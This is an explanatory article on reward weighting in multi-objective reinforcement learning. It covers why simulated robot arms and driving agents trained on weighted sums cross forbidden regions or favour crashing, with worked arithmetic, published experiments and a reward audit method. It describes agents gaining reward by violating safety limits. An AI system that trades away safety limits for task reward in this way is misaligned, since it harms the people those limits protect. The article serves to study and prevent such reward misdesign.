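# How a weighted sum of rewards can make a reinforcement-learning agent ignore a forbidden region

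## Rewards, weights and priorities: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to control robots, among other things, and a robot's job usually comes with a rule about where the robot may not go. For example, an arm may have to fetch a part while staying out of the space where a person works. A common way to train for both is to score progress and safety separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight, and train the program to maximise the total. If the designer picks poor weights, or if one score takes much larger values than the other, the highest total can come from going straight through the forbidden space.

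### Agent, reward and return

Suppose a simulated arm must move its hand to a target point. Between the hand and the target is a marked block of space, the forbidden region, that no part of the arm may enter. Nothing physically stops the arm from entering it, so the arm has to learn to keep out.

The agent is the program that moves the arm. At each time step, the agent reads the state (here the angles and speeds of the joints), picks an action (the next joint positions) and receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the arm's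 motion and in the policy.

Many methods shrink later rewards with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now. Tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps typically don't use discounting, according to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014). The worked example below doesn't use it either.

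The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy has an easy job, since it only has to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a popular algorithm, finds these values by correcting a running estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

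Here s′ is the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in s′. The update makes sense only because the return is a sum, which splits into the immediate reward and the rewards that follow. Roijers and colleagues point out that most standard algorithms depend on this property.

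### Two rewards in one number

The arm's designer can give the task and safety separate rewards. The task reward measures progress towards the target. The safety reward is a penalty for each violation, which is a time step on which any part of the arm is inside the forbidden region. Together they form a vector reward, so every policy has two expected returns, J_task and J_safe. When one policy does better on the task and another does better on safety, these returns alone do not determine which policy is better overall.

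Linear scalarisation settles it by giving each reward a fixed weight and adding:

$$r = w_{task}\, r_{task} + w_{safe}\, r_{safe}$$

The result is again an ordinary problem with a single reward. One line shows why, because an expected sum of weighted rewards equals the weighted sum of the expected returns:

$$E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(w_{task}\, r_{task,t} + w_{safe}\, r_{safe,t}\bigr)\Bigr] = w_{task}\, J_{task} + w_{safe}\, J_{safe}$$

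(The step needs the same discount factor for both rewards.) Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every total by ten and doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the weights affect the ranking only through their ratio, w_safe / w_task, which is called the safety weight.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, say the main benefit of a weighted sum is that the rewards still add up over time, so many off-the-shelf algorithms work unchanged. More complex ways of combining rewards can break this additivity. Roijers and colleagues give a small example in which the score measures how far the total falls short of 3 on each of two objectives. One step earns (0, 3) and the next earns (3, 0). The total is (3, 3), so the shortfall and the score are both zero. Scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. An algorithm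 that learns step by step would therefore be working on a different problem from the one its designer set.

Weights also have an obvious meaning when the objectives can all be valued in the same currency. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, a mine yields several minerals, and the weights are their market prices per kilo. There is no market price for a robot's elbow entering a forbidden region, so the designer has to choose that weight.

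In practice, designers tend to set the weights by trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a water reservoir. The designer puts a large penalty on floods and a reward on power output, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour, then changes the numbers and retrains until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this process semi-blind because the designer sees only the policies produced by the weights that were tried. Outcomes also need not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power may not double the power produced. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, still describe reward design as iterative trial and error, with behaviour highly sensitive to small errors in the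 reward.

### A price, a constraint and a priority

Suppose the arm loses 1 unit of task reward for each step it takes to reach the target, and 1 unit of safety reward for each violation. It can take one of three paths.

| Path | Steps | Violations | Task return | Safety return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the block | 10 | 4 | −10 | −4 |
| Clipping a corner | 27 | 1 | −27 | −1 |
| Around the block | 30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |

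One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A path of 35 steps with one violation would be worse than the detour on both objectives, so nobody would choose it, whatever their preferences. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. If the arm must commit to a single path, all three paths in the table are on the front, so dominance alone can't decide among them.

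With a safety weight of w, the path through the block scores −10 − 4w and the detour scores −30, so the two are level at w = 5. At a weight of 3, the arm goes through the block because the 20 steps it saves outweigh the penalty of 12 for four violations. The exchange rate is the task return that makes up for one violation in the weighted sum. It equals the safety weight times the penalty per violation, so here it is w. No value of w selects the path that clips the corner, because that path beats the detour only when w is below 3 and beats the direct path only when w is above about 5.7. This is an example of a general limit that Tercan and Prabhu mention, that a weighted sum reaches only part of the Pareto front.

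A weight of 6 looks safe here, but that depends on the layout and on the reward scale, which is the size of the numbers that each reward produces per step and over an episode. If the designer raises the penalty per step from 1 to 10, the break-even weight rises to 50 and the arm goes through the block again. With the original scale and a detour of 60 steps, the break-even weight is 12.5, so 6 is again too low.

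The designer can instead use a constraint, setting a limit d on expected violations and looking for the policy with the highest task return that stays within it. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. With d = 0, the arm goes around the forbidden region, however long the detour. With d = 4, it goes through, since a constraint does not reward staying further below the limit than necessary.

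The constraint limits the expected number of violations, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed d in some episodes. With d = 1, the corner path meets the constraint in 27 steps. A policy that goes straight through in one episode out of four and takes the detour otherwise also averages one violation, but it needs only 25 steps on average. It is therefore the better policy under the constraint, even though a quarter of its episodes have four violations each. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as statistical, meaning that it bounds the average cost over many episodes but does not rule out individual violations.

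Constraints and prices are close relatives in the mathematics. A standard way to solve the constrained problem, set out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to look for a balance point of

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \bigl(J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where J_r is the task return of policy π, J_c is its expected cost (here the number of violations), and λ is a multiplier. For any fixed λ this is a weighted sum with λ as the price of a violation. The difference is that the solution method adjusts λ to fit the limit, while under linear scalarisation the designer fixes the price in advance.

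Lexicographic priority ranks policies by safety return first and uses task return only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. The arm therefore goes around the block, and would do so even if the detour took a thousand steps or each step carried a penalty of a thousand units. If the block completely enclosed the target, a strict priority would keep the arm outside for ever.

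Designers therefore often allow a tolerance. In the version that Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use, the first step is to find the best achievable safety return and keep every policy within ε of it:

$$\Pi_{safe} = \bigl\{\pi : \max_{\pi'} J_{safe}(\pi') - J_{safe}(\pi) \le \varepsilon \bigr\}$$

The second step is to pick the policy in that set with the highest task return. Setting ε = 0 restores the strict order.

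In the table the best safety return is 0, so a tolerance of 1 admits the same policies as a limit of one expected violation. The two differ when no policy can avoid violations. Suppose the arm starts inside the block and needs at least two steps to get out, so that every policy incurs at least two violations. The constrained problem then has no solution, because no policy meets a limit of one. The priority with a tolerance of 1 still has a solution, because it allows up to three violations, one more than the minimum. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the distinction with a journey, where "in 30 minutes" is an absolute threshold and "at most 20% slower" than the fastest possible trip is slack measured from the best.

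Researchers disagree somewhat about how different a constraint is from a priority. Roijers and colleagues say that constrained objectives are explicitly prioritised, because any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all. Skalse and colleagues call maximising two rewards in lexicographic order qualitatively different from maximising one under a constraint on the other. Both descriptions fit the example. Unlike a strict priority, which always puts safety first, the constraint does so only until the limit is met, which is why the arm goes through the block when d = 4.

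### Maximum-entropy learning

So far the arm has taken whichever option scores best. Some algorithms deliberately keep the policy random. Maximum-entropy learning adds a bonus to the reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over actions. This helps the agent explore and keeps several ways of doing a task available. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, work with the form that the best policy then takes:

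$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(Q(s,a)/\tau\bigr)$$

The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus, and Q now includes future entropy bonuses. Actions with higher Q-values are more likely, but every action has a nonzero probability. As τ falls towards zero, the policy goes back to picking the best action every time.

This means that the arm may still go through the block even when the safety weight is large enough to make the detour better. With a safety weight of 6 and a single choice at the start, the Q-values are −34 for the direct path and −30 for the detour, ignoring later entropy bonuses. The arm still goes through the block about 27% of the time at a temperature of 4, and about 2% of the time at a temperature of 1. Dividing the temperature by four has the same effect as multiplying both rewards by four. The overall reward scale therefore changes the arm's behaviour even when the safety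 weight stays the same, which would not happen with an agent that always takes the best action.

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, used maximum-entropy learning in the experiment where a simulated robot arm moved through its forbidden block. They leave the temperature out of their formulas because rescaling the rewards can have the same effect. They warn that adding and scaling rewards does not by itself create a priority, because a low-priority reward on a large enough scale can override a high-priority one.

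A designer who puts safety first usually means that no saving in time makes up for a violation. A weighted sum with fixed weights instead sets how much saving is enough. A very large weight on violations might give safety that priority in a particular task, but Skalse and colleagues hold that in general no straightforward single reward does so. Otherwise, any route through the forbidden region that gains more task return than its violation penalties subtract has the higher total, and a learning algorithm that works correctly will tend to find it. The failure is then in the objective, which trades safety against time instead of giving safety priority.

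## The robot arm that reached through the forbidden block

Rietz and colleagues built their robot experiment to test prioritised soft Q-decomposition (PSQD), their method for training an agent on several rewards in strict order of priority. For comparison, they also ran an agent that adds up two separately learned skills, one for avoiding a block and one for reaching a target. That agent moved the arm through the block. This clearly shows a task reward overriding a safety reward, but it is weaker evidence about reward scales and weights because the agent had never trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards.

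### The arm and its two rewards

The arm is a simulated Panda, a robot made by Franka Emika. An action sets nine joint positions, and the state has 18 numbers, two for each joint. The block and the target never move, so the state does not need to describe them.

The safety reward is −10 on every time step when at least one joint is inside the block, no matter how many joints are inside. As Rietz and colleagues describe it, the reward depends only on the joints, so a rigid link between two joints could pass through a corner of the block without a penalty. "Violation" has so far meant that any part of the arm is inside the block, so the penalty covers fewer cases. The task reward is proportional to minus the distance between the hand and the target, plus a bonus of 100 for reaching the target.

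The researchers first trained a separate Q-function on each reward, using soft Q-learning, the maximum-entropy version of Q-learning. Call the two functions Q_safe and Q_task. The baseline agent adds them and picks actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(Q_{safe}(s,a) + Q_{task}(s,a)\bigr)$$

The prioritised agent uses the same two functions, but it first discards every action whose Q_safe is more than a set tolerance below the best available, then chooses among the rest by Q_task. The researchers tested two versions. The "zero-shot" version uses Q_task as originally learned, while the "adapted" version uses Q_task after further training with the discarded actions ruled out.

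The baseline took the arm through the block, and the adapted agent took it around. The zero-shot agent also avoided the block, and the extra training improved its returns considerably. Rietz and colleagues plot the mean returns but describe them only in words, saying that the baseline incurred high safety costs in exchange for lower task costs. Since each violation carries a penalty of 10, readers can convert a safety return on the chart into a number of violations. An undiscounted return of −200, for example, would mean 20 violations per episode. The paper does not say how many episodes or training runs the means cover, so it is hard to tell how reliably the baseline fails even on this one layout.

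The zero-shot agent stayed out of the block using only Q_safe to rule out actions, so Q_safe must have rated the actions leading into the block clearly below the others. The baseline had the same function, so its failure must have come from adding the two functions together, not from Q_safe having failed to learn where the block was.

### The illusion of control

Adding two Q-functions is not the same as training on the sum of two rewards, because of the maximum in the Q-learning update. (Soft Q-learning uses a smoothed maximum, but the argument is the same.) When Q_safe is trained alone, its value for an action assumes that every later action will be the best one for safety. But the running agent picks its later actions by the sum of both functions. Q_safe therefore gives the penalty for entering the block if the arm turns back at once, while the actual arm may keep going. Q_task has the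 same defect, since its values hold only for an arm that always does what is best for the task. Rietz and colleagues call this the illusion of control, a term they take from a 2003 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars.

A small example shows how this can send an arm through a forbidden region even when going around would give a higher weighted sum. Suppose a hand moves one cell at a time on a grid. A forbidden strip, four cells long and one cell wide, lies between the hand and its target, with free cells on either side. Going straight through takes 5 steps and causes 4 violations, while going around takes 7 steps and causes none. Each step reduces the task reward by 1, each violation reduces the safety reward by 1, and the safety weight is 0.75.

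The weighted sum gives −5 − 3 = −8 for going through and −7 for going around, so an agent trained on it goes around. Now add two separately learned Q-functions instead, with the same weight on Q_safe. At the edge of the strip, Q_task rates a step forward at −5. Q_safe rates it at −1, for a single violation, because an agent that cared only about safety would slip out sideways on the next step. The total is −5.75, which beats the −7 for going around, and the hand enters. The same comparison then comes up in every cell:

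| Position of the hand | Total for moving forward | Total for moving sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the strip | −5.75 | −7 |
| First forbidden cell | −4.75 | −6 |
| Second forbidden cell | −3.75 | −5 |
| Third forbidden cell | −2.75 | −4 |
| Fourth forbidden cell | −1 | −3 |

At each step, the sum includes at most one more violation, and its penalty of 0.75 is always less than the two steps saved. By the end, the hand has committed four violations and its total is −8, the worse of the two totals. In this layout, the agent with added Q-functions crosses at any safety weight below 2, while an agent trained on the weighted sum crosses only below 0.5.

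The cure is to learn both functions for the policy that will actually run. Each estimate of Q_safe then moves towards

$$r_{safe} + \gamma\, Q_{safe}(s',a'), \qquad a' \text{ chosen by the combined agent}$$

and likewise for Q_task. If the combined agent would carry on through the strip, Q_safe now counts all four violations at the moment of entry. The two functions then add up to the Q-function of the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars designed their algorithm, Q-decomposition, to learn in this way. The arm baseline did not use it.

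### Five ways of combining the rewards

Rietz and colleagues ran a wider comparison in a simpler setting, where a point moves around a square that runs from −10 to 10 along each axis. The state is the point's position, and each action is a move of unit length. The goal is a band along the top of the square. An arch-shaped obstacle, closed at the top and open at the bottom, stands in the way, so a point that starts underneath it has to move down before it can go around.

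The safety reward depends on the distance d to the obstacle:

$$r_{safe} = \begin{cases} -e^{-d^2/2} & \text{outside the obstacle} \\ -10 - e^{-d^2/2} & \text{inside it} \end{cases}$$

Passing close by therefore also incurs a penalty, about 0.61 per step at a distance of one unit and 0.14 at two. The task reward is −5 on every step until the point reaches the band at the top.

The researchers compared PSQD with five baselines. Two of these adapt soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), standard algorithms that train a policy directly.

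| Baseline | How it combines safety and task | Learns avoidance first |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-decomposition | Adds two Q-functions, both learned for the combined policy | No |
| Added Q-functions | Adds two Q-functions, each learned for its own policy, as on the arm | No |
| Extra penalty | Takes 100 off the task reward for each action that the priority rule forbids | Yes |
| SAC | Gives weight 1 − β to the task and β to staying close to the avoidance policy | Yes |
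| PPO | Same weighting as SAC | Yes |

PSQD and the last three baselines all learned to avoid the obstacle almost perfectly before the task was introduced. The researchers then trained every method on the task and logged the two returns separately to see whether safety worsened as task performance improved. Only PSQD kept its safety return at zero, which the authors equate with no collisions. (By the formula above, the reward is never exactly zero, so this must mean approximately zero.) No baseline settled on a policy that respected the priority. PSQD had a lower task return than the baselines, which the authors attribute to some baselines reaching the goal sooner by a shortcut that involved collisions and that PSQD could not use.

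Soft Q-decomposition is the closest of the five to linear scalarisation. It learns the Q-function of the plain sum of the two rewards, which is equivalent to a safety weight of 1. It collided even though it does not suffer from the illusion of control, so collisions in this environment can happen without that illusion. However, the result covers only one pair of reward scales, and some of the collisions may come from the randomness of a maximum-entropy policy. PSQD gives forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero, an advantage that does not depend on how the other methods weigh their rewards.

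Many designers would first try an extra penalty like this one. Each forbidden action was penalized as heavily as 20 steps of travel, yet the agent, which had taken no forbidden actions at first, later took some. The paper does not separate the possible reasons. From some starting points, the agent may have earned a higher total reward despite the penalty, or it may not have finished learning the penalty's consequences.

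The SAC and PPO results are much weaker evidence about weighted rewards, because their β penalises the new policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from the avoidance policy, rather than multiplying the safety reward. This penalty applies wherever the agent is. Far from the obstacle, where almost any move is safe, copying the avoidance policy slows the task down without making anything safer. Close to the obstacle, a moderate β is still too weak to stop the agent from crossing it to complete the task. These two curves therefore don't show that a weight on the safety reward itself would have failed in the same way.

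The arch also shows the illusion of control in Q_task. The zero-shot version of PSQD never hit the obstacle, but from some starting points in the middle it got stuck underneath and never reached the goal. Its Q_task had been trained on the task alone, with no penalty for going straight up through the arch. Q_task therefore still assigned high values to moving up, while the priority rule excluded the moves that would have taken the agent through. When the researchers retrained Q_task with those moves excluded, the values under the arch dropped and the agent learned to go down and around. It then did about as well as a path-planning algorithm used as a reference. The retraining needed no new runs because it used the stored data from the first round, with the forbidden moves removed.

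The illusion can push an agent into the forbidden region or keep it outside. Entering seems to carry little penalty because Q_safe is based on an early exit, but waiting outside can also seem to lose little reward because Q_task is based on a short way through. Which error has the larger effect depends on the layout and the sizes of the rewards.

### Whether reward scale caused the failure on the arm

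The code repository for the paper offers a diagnosis. frietz58, in *PSQD*, captions the recording of the failed arm with the explanation that the baseline does not avoid the block because of poor reward scale or regularisation coefficients. (Regularisation coefficients are the weights on extra terms in a training objective, such as the entropy bonus. The caption does not say which ones it means.)

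The explanation is plausible, because if the values in Q_task differ between actions by hundreds and those in Q_safe by tens, their sum mostly follows Q_task. The zero-shot agent's success also supports this explanation. Since Q_safe rated the actions leading into the block below the others, multiplying it by a large enough number before adding would presumably have kept the arm out. The paper doesn't report trying this, so it is unclear whether the arm would still have reached the target.

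But there are at least two rival explanations. One is the illusion of control, which affects the arm baseline because of how it is built. In the grid example, this illusion raised the weight needed to keep the hand out from 0.5 to 2. A designer who saw only the final behaviour would think the weight was too low, even though it was high enough for an agent trained on the sum.

The other is error in learning and in choosing actions. With nine joints, an agent can't check every possible action, so soft Q-learning trains a second network to propose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their Q-values. frietz58 calls this set-up very brittle and says it needs careful tuning, especially of the number of samples, the batch size and the learning rate of the second network. An agent that samples its Q-function badly can enter the block even when the Q-function rates the detour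 higher. In their appendix, Rietz and colleagues write that when objectives conflict, the behaviour of an agent without priorities depends on the reward scale, the discount factor and errors in the learned values, which deep networks tend to overestimate.

To tell these apart, someone would have to change one and hold the others fixed, for instance by training the arm on the weighted sum at several safety weights. The paper includes no such experiment for the arm. I would read the caption only as the informed opinion of people who had watched many training runs.

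Rietz and colleagues note that the baseline's inventors never claimed it respects priorities. They say they included it to illustrate how hard it is to express priorities by adding objectives together.

### A real arm that did avoid the obstacle

The baseline comes from *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), in which Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues got it to work on a physical robot with an obstacle in the way. They added Q-functions together to save training time. A robot with ten objectives has 1,023 possible combinations of them, and training a new agent for each would take far too long. Learning ten Q-functions once and combining them as needed is much faster.

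Their formula averages the Q-functions, while the Panda baseline sums them. With two functions, the sum is twice the average, so both balance safety and task in the same way. The doubling only makes the policy less random, as halving the temperature would.

Haarnoja and colleagues knew that the average is generally not the true Q-function of the combined task, and they proved a limit on how much this can cost. Let Q* be the best achievable value for the averaged reward, and let Q^Σ be the value that the composed policy actually obtains. Then

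$$Q^{\Sigma}(s,a) \ge Q^{*}(s,a) - D(s,a)$$

The term D measures how much the two original policies disagree. In any state, the divergence between the policies is zero if they choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows without limit as their choices stop overlapping. The first step to compute D is to find the largest discounted total of this divergence that any sequence of actions could accumulate from a given point. The second step is to add up those totals, again with discounting, along the states that the composed policy visits.

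The authors describe the bound as probably quite loose, and it is least helpful where safety is at stake. At the edge of a forbidden region, one policy would move forward and the other would stay out, so their disagreement, D, is large and the bound permits a large loss. Even a small D would guarantee only a good score on the averaged reward, and a policy with a good score can still enter the region. According to Rietz and colleagues, a 2019 method by Jonathan Hunt and others learns a correction for the disagreement and recovers the best policy for the weighted combination. That method cannot express a strict priority either.

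Composition works well when the skills do not conflict. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a simulated arm that moves in a plane to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position, with any vertical position allowed, and separately to a given vertical position, with any horizontal position allowed. Meeting one goal therefore required little compromise on the other. When the skills were combined to reach both positions at once, the average final distances from three targets were 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 units, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for agents trained directly on each pair of goals. These differences are small compared with the variation between trials.

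The obstacle test used a Sawyer, an arm with seven joints. The researchers first trained it to press one Lego block onto another, which took about two hours and ended with 20 successes in 20 trials. They trained a second policy to avoid a fixed obstacle, then ran each policy and their combination ten times with the obstacle in place:

| Policy | Behaviour at the obstacle | Blocks stacked |
|---|---|---|
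| Stacking only | Collided every time | 3 of 10 |
| Avoidance only | Brought the block close to its target | 0 of 10 |
| Combined | Avoided it every time | 10 of 10 |

Ten trials is a small number for a safety claim, because a policy that failed one time in four would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. But the contrast with the stacking policy is large, and it shows that adding Q-functions does not always lead an arm through an obstacle.

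The Sawyer's avoidance policy left an easier job for the stacking skill. Its reward covered moving towards the target block as well as avoiding the obstacle, and left out only the extra term needed for the final press. The policy had therefore already learned a way past the obstacle, and the stacking skill mainly had to supply the last, precise movement. On the Panda, the safety reward did not include the target. Q_safe had learned to keep out of the forbidden block, and Q_task had learned to reach the target with no penalty for crossing that block, so neither function came from an agent that had needed to find a route around it.

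## Working out what the rewards will pay for, before training

Once the rewards and weights are chosen, a designer can add up the weighted rewards along two routes to see which one the sum favours, without training the agent. For a task like the arm's, this takes a few minutes. It distinguishes a fault in the objective from faults in learning, which may also have sent the arm through the block.

### The break-even weight

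The designer first writes down a few reference trajectories, which are whole episodes described in enough detail to compute the rewards. Often the length of the route and the number of violations are enough. Three trajectories are nearly always worth including: a route through the forbidden region, the best known route around it, and staying still for the whole episode. For each trajectory, the designer adds up the task reward and the penalties separately before applying the weights, so that trying a new weight doesn't require redoing the sums.

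Let G be the task return of a trajectory, C its total penalty written as a positive number, and w the safety weight. Dividing everything by the task weight leaves a total of G − wC. Going through the region wins when

$$G_{through} - w\,C_{through} > G_{around} - w\,C_{around}$$

which rearranges to

$$G_{through} - G_{around} > w\,(C_{through} - C_{around})$$

If the route around the forbidden region has no violations, the route through it scores higher when the extra task return exceeds the safety weight times the penalty. The break-even weight is therefore the extra task return divided by the penalty. Equivalently, the route through scores higher when its extra task return per violation exceeds the exchange rate.

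If training uses a discount factor, each reward has to be discounted according to the step at which it arrives. If the motion or the policy is random, each sum becomes an average over the possible paths.

The designer can prove that a weight is too low by finding a single route through the region that yields more total reward than avoiding it. But to show that a weight is high enough, the designer would have to compare every route through the region that the agent might find, including ones nobody thought of.

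### The arm and its bonus of 100

In the experiment by Rietz and colleagues, the arm loses 10 on every step with a joint inside the block and gains a bonus of 100 for reaching the target. The paper gives no path lengths, so this example assumes that an episode lasts 100 steps, the direct path reaches the target at step 20 with three violations, and the detour reaches it at step 40 with none. The example leaves out the distance term in the task reward for now.

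The paper also doesn't say whether the arm receives the bonus once or on every step that the hand spends at the target. The two readings give very different totals:

| Trajectory | Penalty | Task return, one bonus | Task return, bonus on every step at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 30 | 100 | 8,100 |
| Detour | 0 | 100 | 6,100 |
| Staying still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one bonus and without discounting, the direct path earns no more bonus than the detour, so the detour scores higher at any positive safety weight. Discounting changes this because the detour collects its bonus later. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth about 82 at step 20 and 67 at step 40, so the detour loses about 15. The penalty for three violations around step 10 is about 27 after discounting, so the detour still scores higher at a safety weight of 1, and the two paths break even at a weight of about 0.55. At γ =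 0.97, the detour loses about 25 and the penalty is only about 22, so the direct path scores higher with the same rewards and weights.

If the agent gets a bonus on every step at the target, taking the detour means missing 20 bonuses, or 2,000 in reward. The detour then has the higher return only if the safety weight exceeds 2,000 / 30, or about 67 (about 55 at γ = 0.99). At a weight of 1, one step at the target makes up for ten violations.

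These conclusions don't depend much on the assumed path lengths. If the bonus is repeated and undiscounted, the break-even weight is ten times the number of steps saved divided by the number of violations. At a weight of 1, the direct path therefore wins unless it has more than ten violations for every step it saves. If the bonus is given only once and undiscounted, the detour wins whatever the lengths, as long as it arrives before the episode ends.

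Anyone who reuses this environment should therefore read the repository's reward function and its rule for ending an episode before choosing weights. Scripting the three trajectories and running them through the actual reward code is safer still, because it would settle such questions automatically. Whether the bonus repeats also matters for explaining why the baseline arm failed. If it repeats, the reward scale alone is enough to make the direct path better. If it comes only once, the plain sum probably favours the detour, and the illusion of control or errors in learning become more likely explanations.

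"Probably" is needed because the paper does not give the factor that multiplies the distance. Suppose the hand starts 0.8 metres away and approaches at a steady rate. Its distances add up to about 8 metres over the direct path's 20 steps and 16 metres over the detour's 40. With a factor of 1 per metre, the direct path gains 8 over the detour, well short of the penalty of 30. With a factor of 1 per centimetre, it gains 800, and the break-even weight is about 27 even with a single bonus.

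The distance term is an example of reward shaping, an extra reward that guides learning and does not measure the outcome itself. A designer can keep the guidance without changing the comparison. Potential-based shaping, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, discuss, adds a reward of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is minus the distance to the target and there is no discounting, each step earns the distance by which the hand has moved closer. These amounts add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, which is 0.8 for both the direct path and the detour. The shaping then favours neither. The authors prove that in tasks without a fixed end, potential-based shaping never changes the order of two trajectories that begin in the same state.

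### The arch and its exchange rate

In the task with the arch-shaped obstacle, the penalty is between 10 and 11 for each violation and 5 for each step that doesn't reach the goal. At a safety weight of 1, saving about two steps therefore offsets one violation. Any route through the obstacle that saves more than 2.2 steps per violation has a higher total reward than the route around it, apart from small differences in the penalty for passing close to the obstacle.

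The point can easily save that many steps if it starts under the arch. Suppose that going straight up takes 8 steps, 2 of them inside the obstacle, and that going down and around takes 22. These lengths are also assumptions. Going through saves 14 steps, worth 70, and incurs a penalty of at most 22. The penalties for passing close to the obstacle hardly matter, at about 1.5 for the straight route and 2 for a detour that spends 15 steps two units away. The break-even weight is between 3 and 4.

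The agent that Rietz and colleagues trained on the plain sum of the two rewards collided with the arch, and with these numbers, the objective is enough to explain why. Another of their agents received an extra penalty of 100 for each forbidden action. Crossing the obstacle takes at least two such actions in this layout, so crossing is worthwhile only if it saves more than 40 steps, and the square is only 20 steps across. That agent's forbidden actions are therefore more likely to come from incomplete learning or the randomness of its policy than from too small a penalty.

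### An audit of published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of arithmetic to other people's rewards. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 in detail, usually writing to the authors for information the papers left out. Only one of the 10 had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rule for ending an episode, so gaps like the one about the arm's bonus are common.

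In Knox and colleagues' simplest test, the designer picks two trajectories that almost everybody would rank the same way, then checks that the better one has the higher return. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the 10 rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

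The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this happens. It reportedly pays 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that destroys the car. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route earns 500 for progress and 3 for the speed it has gained, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Its return is 501, compared with 0 for a car that stays parked. The weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times larger for staying parked to earn the higher return.

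The other two rewards passed, but that shows only that they rank a certain crash below staying parked. A second test measures how much risk of a crash a reward makes worthwhile. It uses three trajectories, from worst to best: A is a gamble that fails, B is a safe default and C is a gamble that succeeds. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which gambling and the safe default have the same expected return:

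$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues put the returns at −10.1 for crashing halfway, −1 for staying parked until time runs out and 0.8 for success. Solving for p gives 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. They then convert this into a distance:

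$$\text{km per collision} = \Bigl(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\Bigr) \times \text{route length in km}$$

The 0.5 represents the half of the route that the car covers before it crashes. For a crossing of about 20 metres, the result is 0.11 km. Under this reward, a car that crashed every 120 metres would score higher than one that stayed parked.

The strictest of the nine, a reward for driving through crowds, broke even at 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix lists its crash return as −515.71, which doesn't fit this result, but the reward's own formula gives about −2,342, which does.) Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 travel between collisions by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37 to account for drinking. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

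The comparison with human drivers is rough. The human figures cover police-reported collisions on all kinds of road, while some of the tasks consist of a single turn. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for several papers. But a 2,000-fold gap is too large for these differences to change the conclusion, and the preference test doesn't use human crash rates.

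Knox and colleagues asked the authors how they had designed these published rewards. All eight teams that answered had tuned the weights or terms of a weighted sum by trial and error. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and the length of training used during tuning. A car may avoid crashing in those runs because it has not yet learned how much reward it could gain by driving recklessly. A stronger algorithm, or the same one trained for longer, could then learn to drive recklessly.

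### Both tests on the arm

A designer who puts safety first would rank the detour above staying still, and staying still above the direct path. With a single undiscounted bonus and a safety weight of 1, the totals are 100 for the detour, 70 for the direct path and 0 for staying still. The detour correctly comes first, but the arm earns more by going through the block than by staying still. The weight has to exceed 3.3 to correct that order, or 270 if the bonus repeats.

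The order of the lower two matters whenever the arm has no detour to take. Something may be standing in the way, or training may not have discovered the detour yet. The objective then favours the direct path, even though it passed the comparison between the two routes. (Raising the weight has a cost of its own, since heavy penalties can teach an agent to stop moving.)

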